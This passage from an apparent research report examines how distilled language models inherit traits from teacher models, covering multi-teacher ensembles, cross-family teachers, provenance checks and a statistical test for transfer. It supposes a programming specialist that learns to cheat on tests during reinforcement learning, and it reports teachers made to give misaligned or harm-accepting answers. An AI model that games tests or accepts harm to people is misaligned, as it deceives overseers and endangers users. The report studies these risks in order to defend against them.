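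*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also appears to use one teacher per answer in practice. The report says that the student learns from the expert relevant to each task, and that the software sorts training examples by teacher. The training objective is nonetheless a weighted sum, over more than ten teachers, of the mismatch between the student's probabilities and each teacher's. If every teacher graded every answer, the best the student could do would be to match a weighted version of the log-probability average described above.

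The specialists usually share the student's base model. In Ma and colleagues' method, the student and all the specialists start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. Nvidia made its teachers from the same checkpoint it used as the student, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes two rounds of training, with some of the second round's teachers made from the first round's student. The five specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) all come from one Qwen model, so their weights can be merged.

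The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) is a partial exception. Its student has 0.8 billion weights and its five teachers have 4 billion each, so the student can't have started from the teachers' weights. But all five teachers were built on Qwen3.5-4B, so they could still share any trait that model has.

Developers have a practical reason to stay with one base model. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a larger, stronger Qwen3 model from outside the set, the student got worse at mathematics, and in one version of the experiment its training collapsed.

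A typical ensemble of this kind therefore offers no cross-family protection. The student and every specialist already have any trait that their shared checkpoint has. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, that checkpoint had learned to follow instructions by training on answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If those answers passed on a trait, a vote among the specialists would not reliably remove it.

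The new risk comes from what each specialist learns on its own. For example, a programming specialist might learn to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning and then grade a student with the same base model, which is when non-semantic transfer is easiest. Because each subject has only one teacher, no other teacher dilutes the habit within that subject. The method also transfers what specialists have learned very well. Ma and colleagues' student gained, on average, 94% of the specialists' improvement over the starting checkpoint.

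### What a specialist's grades might pass on

No published study seems to have measured how much of a trait a student inherits through multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or from the averaged probabilities or votes of language-model teachers from different families. The closest work is the consensus defense by Narang and colleagues, but its teachers and student all started from one base model. The best evidence on the risk still comes from single-teacher experiments.

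Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made Llama-3.1-8B teachers that gave bad medical or sports advice, or bad critiques on those subjects. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model. Students with the same base model then answered harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, and the teachers graded their answers. These students ended up giving misaligned answers 67% of the time, compared with 58% for students trained on the teachers' filtered text. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, deleting the student's misaligned answers before the teacher graded them made no difference.

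The type of prompt mattered a great deal. When the teachers graded only answers to mathematics problems, the students' rate of misalignment on medical and sports questions was 24.5%, much lower than 67% but still more than three times the original model's rate. So restricting a specialist to mathematics would probably limit the misalignment it passes on, but students would still be affected on other subjects.

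Askin and colleagues also had one model write the training answers and trained the student to match a different model's probabilities. They used two Qwen3-14B models, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries.

| Model that supplied the probabilities | Model that wrote the answers | Student's average rate of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | Medical tutor | 52.8% |
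| Medical tutor | Sports summarizer | 51.7% |
| Sports summarizer | Medical tutor | 12.8% |
| Sports summarizer | Sports summarizer | 16.4% |

The writer made little difference, so a developer who uses one model as the writer and another to supply the probabilities should worry more about the second model's traits. But both models were misaligned and shared the same base, so the result may not hold for a writer from another family.

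A teacher's grades can also pass a disposition to a student from another family, as they did for the Granite students in Tang and Yen's on-policy test. The Qwen2.5 students there avoided harm 28% of the time after the harm-accepting version of the teacher graded them, and 36% after the harm-avoiding version did. Students graded by the unmodified teacher also scored 36%, so nearly all of the difference came from the harm-accepting version.

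Aligned teachers can have the opposite effect. When Askin and colleagues had them grade misaligned students, the students returned almost to their original behavior. A well-behaved specialist might therefore undo some of the harm another causes. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists safety alignment among the fields for which Xiaomi trained specialists. For the later MiMo-V2.5, the teachers also included a frozen copy of the student, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), to keep the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers might mislead it.

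It isn't clear which specialist would influence the student more. If the safety specialist grades only prompts about safety, the student might behave well on those and keep the programming specialist's bad habits when it writes code. The same danger arises when only one teacher's data covers a subject.

### Adding up what each teacher learned

Some researchers combine several teachers' grades on the same answer, including teachers with different bases. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* that an outside teacher's probabilities reflect both its specialist training and tendencies inherited from its own base, such as favoring long answers. Their method subtracts each base model's output scores from its teacher's, then adds the differences from all the teachers to the student's original scores.

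The effect on a trait depends on where the teacher got it. In the example with three teachers, suppose the student starts with a 1% chance of giving the trait answer. If A inherited its trait from its base, subtracting the base removes it and the student stays at 1%. If A's base also had a 1% chance and A acquired the trait in specialist training, the change in the logarithm of the odds is

log(0.9/0.1) − log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 2.2 + 4.6 = 6.8

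Adding this to the student's starting value of −4.6 gives 2.2, which is a 90% chance. B and C add nothing if their training left this answer unchanged, so they don't dilute the trait. If two teachers had acquired the trait, their combined changes would raise the student's chance above 99.9%. Adding changes together preserves abilities in full, as the developer wants, but it also preserves new traits in full.

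Xu and colleagues tested the method on a student model with 1.5 billion weights. One of its teachers shared the student's base, and another was built on a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. When the researchers combined the two teachers' scores without subtracting the bases' scores, the 7-billion-weight teacher contributed 5.2 times as much as the other. Subtracting them reduced the ratio to 1.44. A developer who counts every teacher equally may therefore still let a teacher with a different base dominate the mixture. Song and Zheng caution that these measurements can't distinguish how much a teacher changed in training from how confident its scores are.

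*Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026) addresses a related problem. A teacher that didn't write the student's earlier training data tends to consistently favor certain stylistic tokens when it grades the student's work. The method estimates this bias and subtracts it, which improved the students' results in mathematics and programming. Either method might also remove some unwanted traits, but the experiments measured only abilities. Xu and colleagues' method also requires access to the exact model each teacher was trained from, which rules out most commercial teachers.

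## What does an outside teacher cost in quality?

A developer who trains a student on text from a well-chosen outside teacher usually loses a few benchmark points and sometimes loses none. The loss is larger when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, because the usual methods work best when the teacher and student are closely related models. The choice of outside teacher can affect quality more than the choice between an outside teacher and a related one.

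### Giving up the developer's own models

The most convenient teacher is often a model the developer already has. Suppose reinforcement learning has made one copy of a base model good at programming. According to *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, training the original base model to imitate that copy recovers the ability with far less compute than the reinforcement learning used. The essay gives a less confident estimate of how much compute distillation saves when the teacher's ability comes from pretraining. Unfortunately, the case that needs the least compute is also the one in which teacher and student share a base model, which makes non-semantic transfer easiest.

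*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) includes a large comparison that helps show what a developer gives up by using an outside teacher. The researchers had 11 reasoning models answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned five base models on each set of answers. The table gives each student's average accuracy (%) on four mathematics benchmarks with its best teacher from its own model line and its best teacher from any other. The only teacher related to the Llama student was Nvidia's Nemotron-Super, which is built on a Llama model.

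| Student | Best related teacher | Best outside teacher | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 77.4 (QwQ-32B) | 77.1 (DeepSeek-R1) | −0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52.0 (QwQ-32B, Qwen-3-8B) | 48.3 (Nemotron-Super) | −3.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 61.9 (Qwen-3-4B-Thinking) | 56.4 (Nemotron-Super) | −5.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 34.2 (Qwen-3-8B) | 33.0 (Nemotron-Super) | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 (Nemotron-Super) | 28.2 (Qwen-3-4B-Thinking) | +4.5 |

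Five of the 11 teachers were Qwen models, so the Qwen students had more relatives to choose from than the Llama student did.

A developer who only wants to avoid a shared base model gives up much less quality. The best teacher for Qwen-3-4B was a reasoning model presumably built on that same base, and Qwen-3-8B and QwQ-32B came within 0.7 points of it. Blank's group found almost no transfer through numbers between Qwen models of different sizes, so using a teacher of another size from the same family may prevent most non-semantic transfer with very little loss in quality. It won't help with traits shared by the whole model line.

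### Is another family's text harder to learn from?

A fair comparison requires teachers of equal strength. The same study included three teachers whose own benchmark scores were almost the same: Qwen-3-8B, Nemotron-Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average of the four Qwen students | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 26.5 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 52.5 | 23.7 |
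| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 46.3 | 17.9 |

The Qwen students did 3 points worse with Nemotron-Super than with the Qwen teacher, and 9 points worse with GPT-OSS-20B. The Llama student's losses were almost as large, even though Nemotron-Super is its relative and the Qwen teacher is not. Yang and colleagues suggest that students find reasoning from distant families harder to absorb, but most of the loss here seems to come from the particular teacher's text rather than the difference in family.

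DeepSeek-R1 is an exception. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 4.7 points lower when trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers than on Qwen-3-8B's, while the Llama student of about the same size scored 1.6 points higher. Sharing a family with its teacher does seem to have helped Qwen-2.5-7B. The study had only one student from outside the Qwen line, so it can't show how often this happens.

Text from another family can also be more familiar to the student than text from its own family. Yang and colleagues measured familiarity by the average negative logarithm of the probability that the untrained student gave each token, so lower scores mean more familiar text. For Qwen-2.5-7B, answers from Mistral's Magistral-Small scored 0.55, compared with 0.65 for Qwen-3-8B's and 1.36 for GPT-OSS-20B's. The most familiar text didn't produce the best student, possibly because it contained little that was new.

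Their proposed measure therefore combines surprise with rank, where rank 1 is the student's most likely token. It divides the sum of the ranks by the sum of the surprises, and a lower ratio is better. A token to which the student gives a 10% probability has a surprise of 2.3, so its ratio is about 0.9 (2/2.3) if it is the student's second choice and about 2.2 if it is the fifth. A first choice with a 60% probability has a ratio of about 2.0, because the student has little to learn from it. Across the 11 teachers, this measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results.

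Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, propose a quicker test. Each candidate teacher restates a sample of problems in up to 100 tokens, and the developer measures how well the untrained student predicts the wording. Students learned more from the teachers whose restatements they predicted better. A restatement contains no solution, so the test separates how the teacher writes from what it has to teach. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that familiar text can teach too little. Neither test measures the teacher's traits.

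### The strongest teacher is often not the best

Several recent comparisons suggest that students don't always learn most from the strongest model, so refusing that model may not reduce quality. *OpenThoughts* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers from each of three teachers and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. When trained on mathematics questions, the student scored 44.2 with answers from QwQ-32B, 41.6 with DeepSeek-R1, and 30.6 with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was stronger than QwQ-32B on average and led it by 23% on one science benchmark.

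The winning teacher and the student were both Qwen models, so this result could also count as evidence for choosing a teacher from the student's own model family. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the Llama student did slightly better with DeepSeek-R1 (28.1) than with QwQ-32B (27.1).

Small students often do poorly with very strong reasoners as teachers. Qwen-2.5-3B scored 29.6 with DeepSeek-R1 and 30.6 with Magistral-Small, both outside teachers, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scores 91.1 on the benchmarks and Magistral-Small only 71.0. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) describes a way to choose teachers based partly on how well their answers suit the student. Compared with picking the best-performing teacher, this method improved students' results by 7% on grade-school mathematics and 2% on a harder set.

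A stronger teacher still helps in some settings. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) used Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters to teach Qwen2.5 students. Distillation helped on all five tasks despite the difference in family, and the larger teacher was at least as good as the smaller one on four of them. The best teacher can also change during training. *Ministral 3*, a 2026 report on models that Mistral distilled from its own larger ones, found that Ministral 3 learned more in pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the stronger Mistral Medium 3. After pretraining, the newer Mistral Medium 3.1 was a useful teacher.

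Sometimes the choice between two good outside teachers matters little. *CLI-Universe* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, using 6,000 recorded solutions from either Kimi-K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.4% to 33.4% with Kimi's data and to 31.2% with DeepSeek's. The improvement with DeepSeek's data was about 93% as large, a difference of about two of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

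Filtering out failed attempts made a larger difference than changing the teacher. Training on 10,000 solutions that included failed attempts gave 28.2%, while training on only the 6,000 successful ones gave 33.4%. A developer who loses two points by switching teachers could recover them by improving the data.

### When teacher and student split text differently

The difficulties are greater with soft labels. To match the teacher's probability for each next token, the student needs the same list of tokens as the teacher. Otherwise, as *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) explains, the usual measure of mismatch isn't defined. *SimCT* (2026) distinguishes two problems: the vocabularies contain different tokens, and the models divide the same sentence at different points. Because of the second problem, the two models' fifth predictions may concern different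 parts of the sentence.

One workaround compares the shortest stretches of text that begin and end at the same place for both models. Suppose the student has one token for "Canberra", while the teacher writes "Can" and then "berra". If the teacher gives these pieces probabilities of 96% and 99%, it gives the whole word

0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95

The developer can compare this with the student's probability for its single token. *CSD* (2026) matches stretches of text this way. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) instead treats text as a string of bytes and counts each teacher token toward the longest student token that it starts with.

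These workarounds can lose information. Multiplying token probabilities along the written text gives the teacher's probability for "Canberra" but not for "Sydney", which might also have been likely. Other methods compare all the probabilities but require exact matches between tokens. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) found that this requirement suppresses important tokens that have no exact partner and ignores useful near matches. Its method allows partial matches, and in all four teacher-student pairings it had the highest average accuracy of the cross-tokenizer methods tested. That ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a shared tokenizer would add.

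Aligning the text doesn't remove the whole disadvantage. *CompassOPD* (Gu, Si and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-4B with each of two teachers of similar ability. The student improved steadily with a Qwen3 teacher but soon leveled off with a Qwen3.5 teacher. The paper counts Qwen3.5 as another family because its vocabulary and training differ from Qwen3's. Using a better Qwen3.5 teacher didn't help, since two that were 16.7 points apart produced students only 0.1 points apart.

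Gu and colleagues explain this by separating a teacher's ability from its family's habits. In on-policy distillation, training encourages a piece of text if the teacher gives it a higher log-probability than the student does. As an invented example, suppose the student gives a good step in a proof a log-probability of −2, a large outside teacher gives it −3, and a small model from the teacher's family gives it −4. The ordinary training signal is

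−3 − (−2) = −1

This discourages the step, because the teacher's family tends to word such steps differently. But the large teacher finds the step more likely than its small relative does, and that difference is

−3 − (−4) = +1

Gu and colleagues train on this second number and add a term that keeps the student close to its starting point. In their data, a weak Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion weights pushed the student in the same direction as the strong teacher on 70% of the text. The table shows average mathematics scores with the strong Qwen3.5 teacher.

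| Student | Before training | After training on the teacher's text | After ordinary on-policy distillation | After the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.1-3B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |

Each on-policy student started from the version already trained on the teacher's text. For Granite and OLMo, training on that text produced most of the total improvement, and it doesn't require matching tokenizers. A developer with an outside teacher can therefore get much of the benefit from hard labels alone. The correction needs a weaker version of the teacher, which Gu and colleagues could also make by switching off parts of the teacher. The correction would cancel traits that both versions have but keep any trait that only the strong one has.

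On-policy distillation may not be the best use of an outside teacher. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), it improved a student with 1.5 billion weights, but less than reinforcement learning without a teacher did.

A student can inherit traits from another family's teacher even when it has difficulty learning from that teacher's probabilities. In the on-policy experiment by Tang and Yen, a Qwen2.5 student, which shares the teacher's tokenizer, improved from 37% to about 54% on science and mathematics questions. Granite, which has a different tokenizer, started at 60% and finished below that in all nine training runs. It had less room to improve, and some answers ran past the length limit. The Granite students still acquired the teacher's disposition toward harm.

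### What providers allow, and what a new teacher brings

A provider's terms can rule out an otherwise suitable teacher. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. Openly released models have their own licenses. DeepSeek's license for R1 allows distillation, while Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires developers who train and distribute a model using its outputs to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Terms change, and a developer who uses several teachers has to comply with each one's terms.

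The loss in quality depends on which models the developer can still use. All 11 teachers in the comparison by Yang and colleagues have downloadable weights, so a developer limited to open models can still choose a good teacher over a poor one. A developer who needs an ability found only in a restricted commercial model may have no substitute.

A new teacher also has to pass its own safety tests, since it may replace a known fault with an unknown one. Dong and colleagues assigned a Qwen teacher five identities in turn. Each became the top-ranked identity in a Gemma student trained on the teacher's data, even though the researchers had excluded every identity name. They warn that a mismatch between models "should not be treated as a reliable safeguard". Testing an outside teacher adds work because the developer probably knows the faults of its own models better.

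Studies of inherited traits often don't report whether using an outside teacher makes the student less capable. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's data but didn't report whether this made the student worse at anything.

### What several teachers cost

The extra computation depends on how the teachers divide the work. If each prompt goes to one teacher, four teachers write no more answers than one would. If all four answer every prompt so the developer can take a vote or pick the best answer, generation takes about four times as much computation for teachers of the same size. The measure by Yang and colleagues allows a developer to choose among 11 teachers, but doing so this way means generating 11 answers for every one kept.

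When solutions involve long reasoning, collecting them from several strong teachers and then filtering them often takes weeks of computation, according to Jin and colleagues. Their method picks one teacher and uses the first part of each solution to predict which problems are worth answering. A student trained on 5,000 of the resulting solutions matched the mathematics score of one trained on 89,000 filtered solutions, and the whole process was 53 times faster. Most of the time saved came from generating fewer solutions, so a developer could use a similar method to choose problems for several teachers.

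Adding sources can make training data worse. When *OpenThoughts* combined sources of programming questions in a dataset of fixed size, the student's average score was 41.3 with the best two sources and 36.4 with sixteen. Those were sources of questions, not teachers, but an ensemble could suffer in the same way if it includes weak teachers just for variety. *OpenThoughts* also found that one teacher could supply variety by answering each question up to sixteen times. In several tests this worked about as well as using more questions, but it wouldn't dilute the teacher's traits.

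Voting may not improve quality enough to justify the extra computation. *OpenThoughts* tested several ways of filtering answers, including keeping only those that agreed with the majority, and none was clearly better than keeping every answer. A developer who uses voting to suppress a trait should therefore count most of the extra computation as spent on safety.

Conflicting answers also shrink the dataset. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all four versions of their teacher answered correctly, which cut the set from 16,364 to about 6,900. Teachers from different families would probably disagree more often than four versions of one model. A rule like this also discards the hardest questions, which are often the most useful for teaching reasoning.

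Models also format answers differently. When Tang and Yen first asked other models to paraphrase open-ended science answers, the paraphrasers left out the required final line in 59% to 68% of cases, so Tang and Yen had to add an instruction to keep it. An ensemble needs similar rules for final answers, code blocks and the length of reasoning, or the student may learn several incompatible formats.

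Well-matched teachers can make up for some of these losses. Sreenivas and colleagues gained 1.30 points by using teachers with complementary strengths. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) trained one student to match both the internal activations and the token probabilities of three separately developed teachers. The student scored 39.4 on a mathematics competition, compared with 36.5 for a method that used only the probabilities. Matching activations requires access to the teachers' weights and might give traits another way to reach the student.

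### A worked comparison

Suppose a developer has trained Qwen2.5-7B on science answers from a Qwen3-32B teacher and then discovers that the teacher readily accepts harm to people. The table below gives Tang and Yen's results for the same student with three possible replacement teachers, which the developer might use to weigh accuracy against the trait. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the share of test scenarios in which the student avoided the harmful option.

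| Teacher | New science and mathematics questions | Other subjects | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting Qwen (the current teacher) | 57.9 | 54.9 | 31.0 |
| Unmodified Qwen | 54.8 | 55.3 | 45.6 |
| Unmodified Mistral | 50.7 | 51.5 | 26.6 |
| Harm-avoiding Mistral | 54.0 | 53.4 | 44.3 |

Switching to the harm-avoiding Mistral teacher costs 3.9 points of science accuracy and adds 13.3 points of harm avoidance, or

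13.3 / 3.9 ≈ 3.4

points of harm avoidance for each point of accuracy. In 1,000 science questions, the student would give about 39 more wrong answers. In 1,000 decisions like those in the test, it would avoid harm about 133 more times.

The unmodified Qwen teacher has a slightly better tradeoff, with a loss of 3.1 points and a gain of 14.6. The accuracy loss isn't statistically significant, and accuracy on other subjects rises slightly. The unmodified Mistral teacher is worse than the current teacher in every column. Changing families helped only when the new teacher was also careful about harm, and a better-behaved teacher from the same family did at least as well. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B have different base models, so the example doesn't include the extra non-semantic risk of a shared base.

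Mistral's answers transmitted less of the disposition than Qwen's. The difference between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions was 13.6 points with Mistral teachers and 27.7 with Qwen teachers. But a Ministral student, which is related to Mistral, also showed a smaller difference with Mistral teachers (6.0 points) than with Qwen teachers (15.2). The weaker transfer therefore seems to come from the Mistral teachers themselves rather than from a mismatch between teacher and student families.

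These figures come from one training run per student. Over three runs with the current teacher, the student averaged 56.9% on the science questions and avoided harm 32.3% of the time. Measured from those averages, switching to Mistral gains about 4.2 points of harm avoidance for each point of accuracy lost, instead of 3.4. A developer of a science tutor that never acts on its own might reject the switch at either ratio, while a developer of an agent that plans delivery routes would have good reason to accept it.

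## How can a developer check that the defense worked?

A developer can check whether the teacher is unrelated to the student, and whether the student has picked up the trait. The second check matters more because many traits pass between unrelated models, but it can only find traits that somebody thought to test for.

### Names can hide a shared base

In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN released HUMAIN M3 and called it a "100% Saudi Model". Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that commenters noticed it was exactly the same size as M3 from the Chinese company MiniMax. The person who announced the model then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's. The coding-tool company Cursor made a similar admission about its Composer 2 model after users spotted references to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer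 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot also called Kimi the foundation of Composer 2 in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Composer 2 would therefore be a poor outside teacher for a student built on Kimi K2.5. Cursor says about three-quarters of the computation behind Composer 2 went into Cursor's own further training. That training might weaken non-semantic transfer, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

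A developer can't rely on public records to learn which base model a model came from. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, naming a base model is optional and nobody verifies the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models there have no documented parentage.

If both models' weights are downloadable, the developer can compare them directly. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply together the weight matrices inside each block of a network, then subtract the part of the result that looks much the same in any trained network. They compare what remains in the two models, block by block, and average the cosine similarities. Fine-tuned or compressed copies of a model score near 1 against the original, and independently trained models score near 0.

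The method classifies two models as related if their score is higher than every score from comparisons with a set of models known to be unrelated. With n independent models in that set, an unrelated model has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of being classified as related, so limiting that chance to 5% requires 19 models. The method made no mistakes on ten public models that share LLaMA-2's architecture, three of which descend from LLaMA-2. Both models must have the same number of layers and the same width, so the method can't compare a model with a smaller version made by removing parts of it.

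Other weight-based methods make finer distinctions. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) shows, using over 110 pairs of models, that weights can reveal whether two models are independent, belong to the same series or share a base. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights, compared with 15 gigabytes for a full seven-billion-weight model.

### Shared training text

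Two models with unrelated weights may still have learned from the same text, or one may have learned from the other. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by their output probabilities, and its scores for 32 open models show that shared data is hard to distinguish from a shared base model.

| Relationship between the models | Similarity | Similarity after correcting for vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 0.48 | 0.35 |
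| Fine-tuned from the same base | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same developer | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| No documented relationship | 0.22 | 0.17 |

A high score is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that two models share weights.

The developer should test the student for the trait before distillation as well as after, because a student that has already learned from its new teacher's outputs may start with some of the teacher's traits. It may also recognize the teacher's style, as the OLMo base model did when it began calling itself Claude. Some overlap between families is documented, such as OLMo 2's training on answers from GPT-4o, and some is only alleged. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers reports that two Chinese developers trained newer models on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

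### Tracing a teacher from writing habits

A model's sentences may show which model taught it, even when its training data are secret. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the same prompts to the suspected student and to a pool of candidate teachers. They replace each word in the responses with its part of speech and count sequences of three to five parts of speech. Qwen-3-8B, for example, often writes "let me" followed by a verb, while Llama-3.3-70B tends to use numbered step headings. The counts form a profile of each candidate, after the method removes patterns that all the candidates use about equally.

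Some candidates' writing resembles everybody's, so the nearest profile isn't always the right one. The method corrects for this by measuring how far the other candidates usually are from each profile. Here is an example with invented distances.

| Candidate | Student's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Spread | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.05 | (0.40 − 0.42) / 0.05 = −0.4 |
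| B | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.05 | (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.05 = −3.0 |

The student is closer to A, but so is everyone else. It is unusually close to B, so B is the likelier teacher.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on twelve public models that other groups had made by further training students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. The method picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all twelve, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. In a controlled test with four candidates, it identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the pool, the method never named another candidate as the teacher.

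The method that picks a student's teacher from a pool of candidates does much worse when the pool contains close relatives of the teacher. For seven models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, it was right every time with the original ten candidates, but only once after six other models that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1 were added. A different method, which compares a student with its own checkpoint from before distillation, still identified the teacher for six of the seven. Developers have that checkpoint for their own student, but usually not for a teacher whose history they want to investigate.

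Later fine-tuning can also hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues trained 36 students on one teacher's answers and then on 800 answers from another. After 15% of the second round, the method identified the second teacher for 33 of them. In a separate set of 18 students, by the end of the second round it could no longer identify the first teacher more often than chance, even with the second teacher removed from the pool. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a model never learned from a given teacher.

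### Asking a model who made it

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) asked 16 models about their identity indirectly, for example through stories or puzzles. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two Qwen versions. The developers may simply have trained the newer versions to give the right name, in which case the lower rates would not show where their data came from.

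Ordinary questioning can also give wrong answers. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Four reasoning models did much better in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), naming the right family in 314 of 320 trials. But a correct brand name doesn't reveal the base model. For example, Composer 2 could truthfully say that it comes from Cursor without identifying the model it was built on.

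### Testing every student for every trait

To find out whether a trait came through, the obvious test is to train a student on the teacher's data and see whether it has the trait. The trouble is that fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's answers. A researcher who tries many traits can also find a few that seem to transfer by luck. With 20 traits that don't transfer and a 5% error rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is

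1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A confusion matrix deals with both problems. The researcher makes one teacher for each trait, trains a student on each teacher's data, and tests every student for every trait. The invented results below show the percentage-point change in how often each student names each animal.

| Student of | Owl | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl teacher | **7** | 3 | 10 |
| Cat teacher | 1 | **7** | 9 |
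| Dog teacher | 0 | 1 | **13** |

If traits transfer, the diagonal (in bold) should stand out. The dog teacher's student names dogs 13 points more often, but the other two students also name them 9 or 10 points more often. Most of the 13-point gain therefore doesn't come from the dog teacher, which a researcher could miss by looking only at that teacher's student.

The statistical version treats each cell as a sum:

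change = overall average + student effect + trait effect + g (on the diagonal only)

The student effect accounts for a student that scores higher or lower on everything, and the trait effect accounts for a trait that rises in every student. The remaining difference on the diagonal is g. In a full table, g equals the diagonal's average minus the average of the other cells, here 9 − 4 = 5 points. The developer can then use a single test to check whether g is larger than chance would produce.

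Choosing the traits in advance guards against lucky traits. The researcher may drop a trait only if giving it directly to the student, for instance with a steering vector, doesn't change the student's behavior. A trait that does change behavior this way but fails to transfer stays in the table and lowers g. The exceedance test used on Pythia and OLMo similarly guards against lucky training recipes.

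Testing all 20 students for all 20 traits takes 400 evaluations. Testing each student for only its own teacher's trait and four others would cut that to 100, but it would make g less certain.

### Results across PolyPythia seeds

The researcher who proposed this method tested it on PolyPythias, a set of Pythia models with 410 million weights, each trained from a different random seed. Most experiments used pairs of existing answers to everyday questions instead of numbers. Steering a teacher toward a topic made some answers more probable, and the student learned to prefer the answer in each pair whose probability had risen more.

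The first experiment used business, politics and entertainment as topics. The diagonal stood out, with g = 0.149 on a text classifier's score (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.238).

The second experiment kept only entertainment and crossed five teacher seeds with five student seeds. Students did not generally learn best from the teacher with their own base model, which would have appeared as a strong diagonal in the results. Transfer was strong mainly among two of the five seeds, and the data from one of these was the most effective for every student. This fits the earlier finding that some Pythia models are good teachers and some are receptive students, whether or not they share a base.

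The result covers one trait in small models. The chosen answers may also have carried faint cues about entertainment, which a model trained from any of the seeds could have learned.

To test the cross-family defense, a developer could use the method to make two tables, one with teachers that share the student's base and one with teachers from other families. If g is clearly positive in the first table and near zero in the second, the change of family probably helped. If g is near zero in both, the recipe may just produce little transfer from any teacher.

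The method misses transfer of traits that all the teachers share. If every teacher flatters its users, every student may learn to flatter, and this will appear in the model as a trait effect, not as transfer. A comparison with the untrained student would show the increase, and a control student could show whether the teachers caused it. The method also underestimates transfer between related traits. When a teacher that prefers vermilion produces a student that prefers red, the transfer falls outside the diagonal and makes g smaller.

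### Choosing the questions

Feng and colleagues recommend scoring answers to both direct questions and open-ended prompts, since many of their students showed a preference only on the open-ended prompts. They ask 50 direct questions 20 times each. They also give open-ended prompts such as "Tell me a short story" and "Describe your perfect weekend" and count the answers that mention the preferred animal. Finally, they start an answer for the student, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measure the probability that the next word is that animal. This measure needs no sampling, but it works only for traits that can be expressed in a word or two.

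The prompts should also resemble the training data. A test that never mentioned Michael would have missed the German answers. For the same reason, an ensemble with a separate mathematics teacher needs tests on mathematics prompts.

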